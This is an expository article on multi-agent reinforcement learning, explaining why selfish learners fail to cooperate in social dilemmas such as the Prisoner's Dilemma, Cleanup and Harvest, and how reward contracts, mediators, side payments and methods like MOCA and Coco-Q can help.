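# Learned commitments, contracts and binding agreements in multi-agent reinforcement learning

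## Why self-interested learners fail to cooperate, and what binding them can change

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, the training algorithm shifts the agent towards actions that earned more. Agents that all receive the same reward form a team, but agents with individual rewards can settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than they could be.

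Self-interested learners usually fail to cooperate because they face a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. One family of remedies, drawn from economics, lets agents bind themselves. They may sign contracts that move reward from one agent to another, make agreements that fix their actions, let a mediator decide for them, or exchange promises backed by punishment. How much any of these could help depends on how learning fails without them.

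### Games, policies and equilibrium

The standard model is the Markov game, which consists of a set of states (the position of every agent and object on a map, for instance), a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward for each agent at each step. An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state, or given whatever it can see of the state.

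An agent's value is the total reward it can expect under everyone's policies, with later rewards counting for less. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) writes this as V_i = E[Σ γ^t R_i(s_t, a_t)], where R_i is agent i's reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is below 1. Welfare is the sum of these values over all agents. In this literature, a "selfish" agent is one trained to increase its own value without regard to the others'.

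A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The definition does not require the outcome to be good, and selfish learners tend to settle at such equilibria whether or not a better outcome exists.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, and why learners end at 1 each

The smallest social dilemma has two agents, two actions and one round. Each cell gives the row agent's reward first.

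| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two agents each receive a reward of 1 if neither cooperates. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. If the agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the agent's expected reward is 1 − p + 2q. The agent's learning algorithm can adjust only p, and raising p lowers the agent's reward at the same rate whatever the value of q, so the algorithm reduces p. The partner's algorithm reduces q for the same reason, and both agents end up with 1 when they could have had 2. Welfare, the sum of their rewards, is 2 + p + q, so it falls as they learn. Each reduction in p lowers the partner's reward by twice as much as it raises the agent's, but the agent learns only from its own reward.

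In the language of game theory, defection is dominant: it pays more whatever the partner does. Mutual defection is then the only Nash equilibrium.

Real partners meet more than once, but repetition often doesn't help simple learners cooperate, even though it lets them answer defection with defection. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual set-up as "independent" learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment and does not reason about how they learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which two such learners played an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with exact information about how their own reward would change with their policy. From random starting points, they still learned to defect with high probability.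 When each agent's update also took account of its effect on the partner's next update, the pair learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The independent learners could also have played this cooperative strategy, but they did not learn it.

Independent learners don't always end up defecting. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. It proves that two Q-learners can move from constant defection to a cooperative policy under certain conditions, including that the agent learns in self-play. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports that even Q-learners with no memory of past play drift in and out of cooperation, though only when the gains from joint cooperation are large. Both results come from very small games,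 and system designers couldn't rely on cooperation arising this way.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the one-round game with the rewards above and told each to maximise its own points. Most of the models defected nearly always, though the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time. The average score was 1.097. The researchers then simulated a population in which better-scoring models spread and worse-scoring ones shrank, and the average fell to 1.000. Much of this result is due to the instruction to maximise points, so it is better evidence of how these models play a selfish role than of how they would act without one.

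### Cleanup and Harvest

In the Prisoner's Dilemma an agent cooperates by choosing a single action, but in richer environments cooperation takes hundreds of steps, and no single step amounts to cooperating or defecting. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperativeness as a property of whole policies. Two environments from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) have become the standard test beds. In both, five agents move about a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat.

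In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a river elsewhere on the map. Waste collects in the river until it reaches saturation, at 40% coverage. Apples appear more slowly as waste builds up, and at saturation they stop appearing. Each episode starts with the river saturated, so no agent can eat until one has cleaned. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent can't eat while it is at the river, so each agent does better if another cleans. Economists call this a public goods problem.

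Harvest is a commons problem in which agents are tempted to take too much. The chance that an apple grows back on a given step depends on how many other apples remain within two squares: 0.05 with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. A patch stripped of all its apples therefore stays empty for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. The group does best if everyone leaves some apples unpicked, but any agent that holds back risks losing those apples to the others.

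*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation of these and similar environments, measured the loss. In Clean Up, independent learners had a mean return of 0 with individual rewards and 970 when the same algorithm used one reward shared by all the agents. In the open-field version of Harvest, the returns were 67 and 420. Such figures can't be compared directly across papers, because each group changes the map, what agents can see and which actions they have. For example, the original games include a beam that lowers the target's reward by 50 and the user's by 1, but Christoffersen and colleagues left it out of their Harvest.

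The two environments also give agents different reasons to defect. Researchers distinguish greed, where defecting earns more than cooperating when others cooperate, from fear, where defecting earns more when others defect. The Prisoner's Dilemma above has both (3 is more than 2, and 1 is more than 0). To see which applied in each environment, Guo and colleagues mixed policies trained on shared reward with policies trained on individual reward and compared what each kind earned. In Clean Up, they found greed. Apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough are cleaning, an agent does better by not cleaning. In Harvest, they found mainly fear. An agent surrounded by cooperators did better by cooperating, but a single defector could ruin everyone by eating the last apple in patch after patch.

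If fear is the only reason an agent defects, it may be enough to assure the agent that the others are bound. Against greed, that assurance does not help and can make things worse, because the agent's temptation to defect grows as the others become more reliable. A commitment then has to bind the agent itself or reward it for cooperating. I would be cautious about the classification of Harvest, though, because the comparison involves only two kinds of trained policy, and a subtler form of overeating might earn high rewards among restrained neighbours.

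Even apart from incentives, cooperation is hard to learn in both environments because defection is rewarded at once and the damage comes later. A learner has to connect a bare patch with what it ate many steps earlier. Hughes and colleagues tested how much this delay matters by giving each agent a penalty for collecting more reward than the others. Groups of five with this penalty learned to keep the river clean, with two agents doing most of the work. When the researchers delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. With any method that changes rewards, agents probably learn much more easily from a change that comes with the act than from one that comes at the end.

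### Commitments, and three things that resemble them

A shared reward and a built-in dislike of inequality both change the agents' objectives, so someone must control every agent's training. A commitment leaves each agent as selfish as before, but removes one of its options or changes an option's payoff before the agent chooses.

Predicting what a partner will do does neither. If an agent is 95% sure that its partner will cooperate, the formula above gives an expected payoff of 1.9 for cooperating and 2.9 for defecting. The gap stays at 1 even if the agent predicts its partner more accurately.

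Cheap talk is communication that doesn't bind the sender or directly change the payoffs. A player who says "I will cooperate" before the game still earns more by defecting. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues list cheap talk among the devices that cannot resolve a social dilemma. It can be useful when agents want the same outcome and only need to agree on a plan.

Some threats are credible without a binding commitment, but others are not. If the fining beam is added to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward after the round to reduce its partner's reward by 50. Threatening to fine a partner for defecting would deter any partner that believed the threat. But once the partner has defected and no rounds remain, an agent that fires the beam loses 1 and gains nothing, so a selfish agent won't fire. A Nash equilibrium can still depend on such a threat, because if the partner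 gives in, the agent never has to carry it out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring that no agent could gain by deviating alone at any point the game could reach, including points it never reaches in practice. A threat meets this stricter standard if carrying it out would benefit the agent when the time came, as it may when the agents will meet again. Otherwise, the agent needs a commitment to make the threat credible.

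Not every commitment helps, either. If one agent visibly gives up the ability to defect, its partner gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so it defects. If the agent instead commits to cooperate when the partner cooperates and defect otherwise, the partner gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. The central distinction in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of the field, is that a conditional commitment, unlike an unconditional one, is enough to overcome the Prisoner's Dilemma. Conditional commitments are also harder to build, because something must observe what the partner does and make the agent's response depend on it, and neither agent can do this unaided when both move at the same time.

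### Three questions to ask of any device

The devices researchers have given learning agents differ in what they bind, whose consent they need and what enforces them. The enforcer may be the environment's code, a judge, a mediator or the other agents.

| Device | What it binds | Who must consent | Who enforces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward contract | Reward: transfers follow an agreed rule, and actions stay free | Every agent; one refusal blocks it | The environment's code, which alters the rewards |
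| Action contract | Action: the agents must make the promised moves | The agents that are party to it | The environment's code, which forces the moves |
| Mediator | Choice of delegate: an agent that delegates gives up its own move | Each agent, for itself | The mediator, which acts for those who delegated |
| Gift | Nothing | The giver alone | Nobody; the transfer is complete once made |
| Promise backed by sanctions | Nothing but a promise | The agents that make it | Other agents, by imposing a cost on whoever breaks it |

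Whether selfish agents will sign an agreement depends partly on what it binds. An agent compares any offer with its outside option, the reward it expects without an agreement, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that in Cleanup no agent would accept an action contract to clean the river, because its work would benefit the others. A reward contract can make signing worthwhile by paying the agent for each piece of waste it removes.

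Requiring consent protects an agent from ending up with less than it expects to get by refusing the agreement, but doesn't guarantee it a fair share of the gains.

Whether an agent can break an agreement depends on how the agreement is enforced. An agent can't break a reward contract of the kind Christoffersen and colleagues define, because the contract allows any action and the code adjusts the agent's reward accordingly. With a promise, an agent can agree, collect the benefit and then defect. An agent that does so when defecting increases its reward is a deviator, so a promise's effectiveness depends on the sanction for breaking it.

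Even perfect enforcement can make cooperation stable without guaranteeing that agents will cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators can each sustain mutual cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But in their version, where the agents propose terms and vote on them, there is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which everyone rejects the contract and defects. Ruling out this equilibrium requires tighter rules about who may propose a contract and what it may contain.

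## Contracts that move reward: the definition and the welfare guarantee

In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), the preprint of *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen and colleagues claim that with a rich enough choice of reward contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises welfare. This is stronger than claiming that contracts can sustain cooperation, because mutual defection would no longer be an equilibrium. The claim depends on who may offer a contract, what the contract can observe and how the other agents respond. With more than two agents, the rule for responding must be stricter for the claim to hold.

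### The contracting augmentation

In a Markov game with several agents, a reward contract (called a formal contract in the original papers) is a function θ that assigns each agent i a transfer θ_i(s, a) for every state s and every combination of actions a. The transfers sum to zero across agents, so any reward one agent gains through the contract comes from the others. A contract can also include transfers made on signing, which must sum to zero as well.

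Christoffersen and colleagues build a larger game around the original one. One agent has the role of proposer, and play goes as follows.

1. The proposer picks a contract from a set of permitted contracts, written Θ.
2. At the next step, the agents accept or reject it, all at the same time.
3. If all of them accept, the signing payment changes hands and the contract becomes part of the state. From then on, agent i's reward at each step is R_i(s, a) + θ_i(s, a). If any agent rejects, they play the original game with its original rewards.

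The larger game is also a Markov game, with proposing and accepting contracts as extra actions, so the usual equilibrium definitions and learning algorithms apply to it.

A reward contract changes the reward for an action but does not restrict which actions an agent can take. An agent that has agreed to transfer some of its reward if it defects can therefore defect, make the transfer, and still comply with the contract.

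### The Prisoner's Dilemma under a contract

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Suppose the proposer offers a contract under which an agent that defects alone pays t to the agent that cooperated. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 3 − t and cooperating still earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns t and defecting still earns 1. Both comparisons favour cooperation once t is above 1. At t = 1.5 the rewards are:

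| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns an agent half a point more whatever its partner does. A single transfer removes both greed and fear as reasons to defect, because it reduces what a lone defector keeps and compensates the exploited partner.

Under this contract each agent ends with 2, but the proposer can do better. The other agent's outside option is 1, so it would accept worse terms. The proposer can add a signing payment of 1 from the other agent to itself:

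| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Proposer cooperates** | 3, 1 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| **Proposer defects** | 2.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 |

The signing payment shifts each agent's payoff by the same amount in every cell, so it doesn't affect either agent's choice of action once the contract is in force. Both cooperate, and the proposer ends with 3 and the other agent with 1, which equals its outside option.

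The other agent cannot credibly hold out for an even split. If the proposer asks for 0.99, accepting leaves the other agent with 1.01 and rejecting leaves it with 1, so subgame-perfect equilibrium requires it to accept. At a payment of exactly 1 it is indifferent, but in equilibrium it must accept. If it rejected 1 but accepted anything less, the proposer would have no best offer, because it could always ask for slightly more and still stay below 1, and so there would be no equilibrium. If payments had to be in whole hundredths, there would be a second equilibrium with a payment of 0.99 and the same welfare of 4.

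### Why a selfish proposer maximises welfare

Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem extends this reasoning to any fully observed Markov game. Let W\* be the highest welfare that any joint policy can produce, π\* a joint policy that produces it, and o_i agent i's outside option. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, W\* is 4 and each o_i is 1.

The proof first bounds the proposer's value. Since transfers sum to zero, no contract can give the agents more than W\* in total. Each of the other agents can secure its outside option o_i by rejecting. The proposer can therefore get at most W\* minus the sum of the others' outside options. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this bound is 4 − 1 = 3.

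A contract with a penalty and a signing payment reaches this limit. An agent that departs from π\* pays a penalty P, which the others share equally. On signing, each of the other agents pays the proposer V_i(π\*) − o_i, its full gain from π\* over its outside option. This amount can be negative for an agent that does unrewarded work under π\*, such as cleaning the river in Cleanup, in which case the proposer pays the agent.

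P must be large enough to deter an agent from departing from π\* and to compensate the others if it does. Suppose there are five agents, rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. No agent's discounted total can then exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. If P is a little above 400, an agent that departs from π\* while the others follow it pays over 400 to gain at most 100. An agent that follows π\* while another departs receives over 100, which covers anything it could lose. By following π\*, each agent therefore guarantees itself at least V_i(π\*), before the signing payment, whatever the others do, so it must get at least this much in any equilibrium under the contract. These amounts already add up to W\*, so no agent can get more, and the agents' behaviour must maximise welfare.

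The compensation matters in long games. A transfer of 1.5 is enough for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But if two patient agents played repeatedly under that contract, a lone cooperator would get only 1.5 in a round, and the pair could settle into an equilibrium averaging less than 2 each, sustained by threats of worse payoffs. A transfer of 2 or more guarantees an agent that always cooperates at least 2 every round, which rules out such equilibria.

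It remains to show that a selfish proposer will choose a contract that maximises welfare. The proposer can get at most W\* minus the sum of the others' outside options. It can get as close as it likes to this limit by leaving each of the others slightly better off than their outside option, so it won't accept less than the limit in equilibrium. Each of the others gets at least its outside option, so the total is W\*. The proposer maximises the total because it keeps everything above a fixed amount, the sum of the others' outside options.

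This argument assumes that each agent's outside option is the same whichever contract the agents reject. That may fail when the original game has several equilibria. Suppose the maximum welfare is 4.5, and the original game has one equilibrium that gives the proposer 3 and the other agent 1, and another that gives them 1 and 3. The agents could play the first if the proposer made no serious offer and the second if the other agent rejected one. The other agent would then need at least 3 to sign, which would leave the proposer with at most 1.5. The proposer would therefore prefer to make no serious offer and take 3, and welfare would stay at 4. This can't happen if policies depend only on the current state and the state doesn't record rejected contracts, but it could if agents remember past offers.

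### What a contract has to detect

The guarantee requires a rich enough set Θ. The richest choice contains every possible rule for zero-sum transfers, but that set is too large for any learner to search. Five agents with eight actions each have 32,768 joint actions in every state, and a contract could set four transfers independently for each one.

The proof uses only one contract from this set. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a much smaller set is enough if its contracts can detect deviations from welfare-maximising behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract needs only two numbers, the transfer and the signing payment. In richer environments, the designer has to find an observable event that distinguishes agents doing their part from those that aren't, such as the removal of a piece of waste.

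A contract can fail to sustain cooperation if its code detects only that somebody has deviated, and not who. Suppose the code can detect only whether both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated. A contract can then transfer x from the second agent to the first if they did and y if they didn't, where a negative number reverses the transfer. The first agent will stick to mutual cooperation only if 2 + x is at least 3 + y, which requires x to exceed y by at least 1. The second agent will stick to it only if 2 − x is at least 3 − y, which requires y to exceed x by at least 1. No such contract can satisfy both conditions, because any penalty on one agent is a reward for the other and the code can't identify which of them to penalise.

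The later journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), also covers contract spaces that don't meet this condition. It shows that richer spaces lead to higher welfare, even when agents can't observe the full state. This is weaker than a guarantee of maximum welfare, but it simplifies the designer's problem. Allowing more contracts doesn't make the agents' incentives worse, so the drawback of a rich space is that learners have more to explore. Experiments are needed to determine whether learning algorithms can find good contracts in practice.

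### Hidden information, limited funds and a second proposer

In the theorem, full observation lets the contract detect who deviated and lets the proposer know what the others would accept. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other agent's outside option is 1 in 80% of games and 1.8 in the other 20%, and neither the proposer nor the contract's code can observe which applies. If the proposer offers terms that leave the other agent with 1, it gets 3 when the agent accepts and its own outside option of 1 when the agent refuses, an average of 2.6. If it offers 1.8, the agent always accepts, but the proposer gets only 2.2. A selfish proposer therefore makes the first offer, and in 20% of games the agents reach no agreement, although both could have gained from one.

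The theorem also relies on large transfers. In the five-agent example, the penalty of 400 is four times the most that an agent could earn in the whole game. A simulation can impose this penalty because reward can be made as negative as needed, but an agent with a limited budget couldn't pay it. If a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma could pay at most 0.8, it would keep 2.2 and still prefer to defect against a cooperator. The penalty of 400 is a worst-case figure that works regardless of the game's details. Many games need much less, but some payment limits are too low for any contract to work.

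Reward must also be transferable, and Tewolde and colleagues object that it often isn't. For example, someone who is attached to an object loses more by giving it away than the recipient gains. Adding up rewards across agents and transferring them makes most sense when the rewards stand for money or something similar.

The restriction to one proposer is essential. In an appendix, Christoffersen and colleagues consider a single agent that proposes repeatedly, then give an example in which having two proposers makes equilibria inefficient because one can worsen the other's outside option. A variation on the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why an agent might do this. Suppose that an agent, before making its offer, can give up 0.5 of its reward to reduce its partner's outside option from 1 to 0. Unless an earlier agreement prevents this, the agent gains from doing it. Its partner will then accept terms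 that leave it with nothing, so the agent takes all 4 and nets 3.5, compared with 3 if it had left the outside option alone. Welfare falls from 4 to 3.5. A single proposer that makes its offer before anything else happens has no chance to use up reward weakening the others first.

### When no single vote decides

An offer made to several agents may fail even if it would benefit all of them. In Tewolde and colleagues' three-player public goods game, for example, each player has 1 unit to keep or contribute. Contributions grow by half, and the three players share the result equally. If nobody contributes, each player ends with 1, and if everybody does, each ends with 1.5. A player that keeps its unit while the other two contribute ends with 2, so selfish players keep their units.

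Suppose the first player proposes a contract that makes contributing worthwhile and leaves the proposer with 2.1 and the other two with 1.2 each. The other two would both gain if they signed. But if each expects the other to reject, neither can gain by changing its vote alone, so both may as well reject. A better offer wouldn't help, because they can reject every contract for the same reason. After the rejection everyone keeps their unit, which is the equilibrium of the original game. These strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium with welfare of 3, when 4.5 was available.

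Christoffersen and colleagues have the agents accept or reject at the same step, and subgame perfection alone doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which they all reject. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge such an equilibrium in their own version of contracting. Yet Haupt and colleagues still claim in their abstract that all subgame-perfect equilibria are socially optimal, provided the game is fully observed and the space of contracts is rich enough.

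With two agents, the claim holds if making an offer counts as consenting to it, because the other agent's vote then always decides the outcome. If the proposer must also vote at the same time, universal rejection becomes possible again.

Either of two changes would make the theorem hold for three or more agents. The agents could answer in turn, each seeing the answers before its own. If everyone else has accepted, the last agent decides the outcome and will accept any contract that improves on its outside option. The agent before it can foresee this and accepts too, and so on back to the first. Alternatively, the agents could still vote simultaneously, and the theorem could cover only equilibria in which no agent uses a weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Rejecting a contract that would benefit the agent is such a strategy,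 because it makes no difference if someone else rejects and leaves the agent worse off if everyone else accepts.

Voting in turn is probably the safer choice for a system designer, because a learning algorithm may take a long time to discard a weakly dominated vote. Suppose one agent proposes and four respond, and all four have learned to reject but still accept 5% of the time while exploring. A responder's vote affects its reward, and so gives it something to learn from, only when the other three all accept, which happens by chance in one round out of 8,000.

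### Who gets the gains

Even where the guarantee holds, the proposer takes all the gains from cooperation, leaving the others no better off than they would have been without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues distinguish the efficiency of the outcome from its fairness.

In a game from Tewolde and colleagues, one agent chooses between an action that earns it 1 and its partner nothing, and an action that earns it nothing and its partner 10. Without a contract, it takes the first action. Tewolde and colleagues consider a contract in which the partner pays 5 for the second action, so that each ends with 5, more than the first agent could earn in the original game. But a selfish partner proposing the contract would offer only 1 and keep 9. If the first agent were the proposer, it would ask for all 10. The first agent takes the second action under all three contracts, which differ only in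 how they divide the 10.

The economist Ronald Coase made a similar argument in 1960 about activities that harm other people, such as pollution. If the parties can bargain at no cost, they will agree on whatever produces the most value overall, regardless of who holds the legal right. The right determines who pays whom. In the contracting game, the outside option has much the same role as the legal right, and which agent proposes the contract determines who keeps the surplus.

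Real bargaining usually involves friction, most of which a single take-it-or-leave-it offer removes. Without a central proposer, economists often aim for a weaker guarantee. *Contractual Chains* (2024) studies a network of players who can contract only in pairs. Third parties can't dictate a contract's terms, and no contract can depend on another, since a court enforcing one pair's agreement may not see anyone else's. The paper examines whether some contracting procedure gives every game in a given class at least one efficient equilibrium, and finds that this is possible when players form or revise their contracts in sequence. Christoffersen and colleagues make the stronger claim that all equilibria are efficient, for a setting where one agent can write a single contract covering everyone.

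Efficiency doesn't require such a lopsided division. If a rule obliged the proposer to give the other agent half of any gain over their outside options, the proposer would still want that gain to be as large as possible, and the Prisoner's Dilemma would end at 2 each. Fairness and efficiency conflict when a rule limits payments and lets the proposer do better from a smaller total. For example, if one contract yields 2 for each agent and another yields 2.5 for the proposer and 1 for its partner, the proposer will pick the second unless a side payment lets it claim more under the first. The second contract wastes 0.5. Removing the signing payment to make the division fairer could therefore reduce welfare in some games.

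A party that cares about fairness can also write the contracts. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) train a principal, a party that sets the terms on which other agents work. The principal learns to offer every agent the same linear contract, which pays in proportion to results. In a sequential social dilemma, this equalised the agents' outcomes without reducing overall performance. However, this approach depends on someone giving the principal a concern for fairness, whereas Christoffersen and colleagues need only a selfish proposer.

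A designer who wants to keep selfish proposers could draw the proposer at random before each game. Each game would still have only one proposer, so the efficiency argument would not change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent's expected payoff before the draw would be 2, though any single game would give one agent 3 and the other 1.

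## Training agents to use reward contracts

The welfare theorem applies to agents that already play an equilibrium. Learners start from arbitrary behaviour, and at first they can't tell what a contract is worth, because its value depends on how everyone will act once it is in force.

Under the Prisoner's Dilemma contract with a transfer of 1.5 and a signing payment of 1, both agents cooperate in equilibrium, and the agent that signs ends with 1, the same as if it had refused. But if both agents have learned to defect and keep defecting for a while after signing, the signer ends with 0, because it has made the signing payment and got nothing in return. It therefore learns to refuse. The agents then get no practice at playing under the contract, so neither discovers that cooperating would now earn it more. Removing the signing payment doesn't solve the problem, because the rest of the contract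 transfers nothing while both agents defect, so they have no reason to prefer signing.

Larger groups make this harder, since one refusal is enough to keep every agent from practising under a contract.

### What the designer chose in advance

The experiments in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* reduce the search by restricting the contracts that agents can offer. In Cleanup, a contract sets how much the other agents pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes, from 0 to 0.2. An apple gives a reward of 1, so at the top rate removing five pieces of waste earns as much as eating one apple. In Harvest, a contract sets how much an agent pays for eating an apple in a sparse area, up to 10.

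These choices solve much of the problem before training starts. The designer has identified the act that helps or harms the others, decided who pays whom and set the range of prices. The agents still have to learn how to act at each price, which price to propose and whether to accept. In Harvest, any price above 1 makes eating a sparse apple an immediate loss, so a proposer that picked a price at random from the range would deter the harmful act about nine times out of ten. Both contracts also pay or charge the agent as it acts, which avoids the problem Hughes and colleagues found with delayed penalties.

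A small contract space also has drawbacks. Proposers cannot offer more than 0.2 for cleaning, even if that were too little to make it worthwhile. The Harvest contract can deter agents from eating the last apples just before the episode ends, when leaving them no longer benefits anyone.

### Learning to act first and to bargain second

Christoffersen and colleagues address the remaining difficulty with a two-phase method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA. The name refers to multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a single policy can learn to pursue many mixtures of goals if its input specifies which mixture currently applies. In MOCA, the contract specifies the mixture.

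1. In the first phase, the training program draws contracts at random from the permitted set and puts them in force without asking for consent. The agents learn to act under whichever contract applies.
2. In the second phase, the program freezes what the agents have learned about acting. They now learn only what to propose and whether to accept.

Suppose the permitted contracts for the Prisoner's Dilemma set a transfer from 0 to 2, with no signing payment. During the first phase, the agents learn to defect when the transfer is below 1 and cooperate when it is above 1. By the second phase, a transfer of 0.5 reliably gives each agent 1, and a transfer of 1.5 reliably gives each agent 2. The proposer can learn to offer a transfer of 1.5, and the other agent can learn to accept it, because neither has to guess how the other will behave after signing.

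The theorem assumes that the outside option is the same whichever contract the agents reject. Freezing the policies also satisfies this assumption, provided that the frozen policies see only the contract in force.

Any mistakes from the first phase become permanent. If the agents settled into poor behaviour under a good contract, the proposer will undervalue that contract in the second phase, and bargaining will not reveal the error. The method also needs someone who can impose contracts during training, even though the agents can refuse them afterwards.

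### Results in five environments

Christoffersen and colleagues tested MOCA in two single-move games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods, and in three environments that unfold over time: Cleanup, Harvest and a traffic simulation in which vehicles must merge. They used groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents and repeated each experiment five times. All methods used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update.

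The experiments compared MOCA with four alternatives. In separate training, each agent maximises its own reward. Joint training optimises welfare directly. Gifting lets agents transfer reward unconditionally. In plain contracting, agents can use the same contracts as in MOCA but learn to propose, accept and act all at once.

MOCA generally reached higher welfare than separate training and gifting, including in the merge, and in some cases it did better than joint training. Plain contracting fell short in the larger Cleanup games, as one would expect, because many agents have to accept a contract before any of them can practise under it, and cleaning benefits the group only after a delay. MOCA was not the best method in Public Goods. That game has a single move, which leaves little to learn about acting, so training in two phases may help little there.

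Harvest with two agents barely tests contracts, because selfish agents already do nearly as well as possible. Two agents probably pick apples too slowly for restraint to matter much. The evidence from Harvest therefore comes from the larger groups.

Christoffersen and colleagues report welfare in charts, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences. They ran each setting five times, which is not many for algorithms whose results vary with the random seed. The experiments still show that selfish deep learners in groups of up to eight can find useful contracts, provided that the contract space includes such contracts and the training procedure lets the agents practise.

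### Why contracts sometimes beat joint training

Contracts can't raise welfare above the maximum possible in the original game. Joint training optimises for that same maximum without accounting for agents' incentives, so if it found the best behaviour, contracting could match its welfare but not exceed it. When MOCA achieves higher welfare, joint training has therefore failed to find the best behaviour.

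One likely reason is that a single learner controlling eight agents, with eight actions each, has 16,777,216 combinations to choose from at every step. Under a contract, each agent chooses only among its own eight actions.

The contract also rewards useful actions sooner than joint training does. In Cleanup, an agent under contract receives a reward as soon as it removes waste, whereas an agent rewarded only with total welfare has to learn that cleaning leads to more apples later. To separate the benefit of contracting from that of the earlier reward, researchers could add a cleaning bonus to joint training, or impose a good contract without bargaining, and measure how much welfare changes.

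Guo and colleagues' results with a shared reward show that optimising welfare directly can work well in Cleanup. Joint training in the MOCA experiments is a useful comparison, but not an upper bound on what cooperative agents could achieve.

The 2024 journal version by Haupt and colleagues covers the same kinds of environment: single-move games, traffic, pollution and a shared resource. It mainly adds the theoretical result on richer contract spaces. Enlarging the contract space means that MOCA's first phase has to cover a larger range of contracts.

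### An earlier method for two players

A decade before MOCA, *Coco-Q* (Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues, 2013) combined reinforcement learning with side payments. It learns "coco" (cooperative/competitive) values, which specify what each of two players should receive when they can make binding agreements and transfer reward.

The calculation splits a game into a part where the players' interests coincide and a part where they conflict. If A and B are the two players' rewards, the first player's coco value is

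max (A + B)/2 + value of the zero-sum game (A − B)/2.

The first term is half of the highest total that the players can reach together. The second term is what the first player can secure when each player tries to do better than the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first term is 2. The second term is 0, because both players defect and neither gains an advantage. Adding the two terms gives each player 2.

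The division is less even in the previous section's game, where one agent chooses between earning 1 for itself and earning 10 for its partner. Each agent starts with 5, half of the highest total. In the competitive part, the first agent would keep the 1 and finish 1 ahead, which adds 0.5 to its value and subtracts 0.5 from its partner's. The first agent therefore receives 5.5 and its partner 4.5. In the contracting game, a selfish proposer would have left the other agent with its outside option and taken the rest. Coco values have no proposer, and the division depends on how well each player could do at the other's expense.

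Sodomka and colleagues extend this calculation from single-move games to games with many states, and prove that a simple variant of Q-learning converges to the correct values. Coco-Q assumes a binding agreement and calculates its terms from both players' rewards, while MOCA's agents have to learn whether to sign. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) notes that Coco-Q is limited to two players and develops a related approach for larger groups.

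### A principal that learns what to pay

In most later work, a principal outside the game writes the contracts instead of one of the agents. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) train a principal that offers payments at every step and learns which situations call for them. This removes much of the hand-designed structure that Christoffersen and colleagues relied on.

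The principal can pay agents but can't fine them, a restriction that economists call limited liability. This makes cooperation more expensive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns an agent 1 more than cooperating, so the principal has to pay each agent at least 1 to cooperate, or at least 2 in total for a welfare of 4. A reward contract with a transfer of 1.5 achieves the same result without any payment, because only an agent that defects alone has to pay.

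Ivanov and colleagues' algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best response to the principal's current payments and finding the principal's best payments given how the agent responds. They prove that, for a single agent in a game of T steps, this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. Behaviour settles first at the last step, because nothing comes after it, and then at each earlier step in turn. With several agents there may be many equilibria, so the principal looks for payments that make each agent's recommended action its best choice whatever the other agents do.

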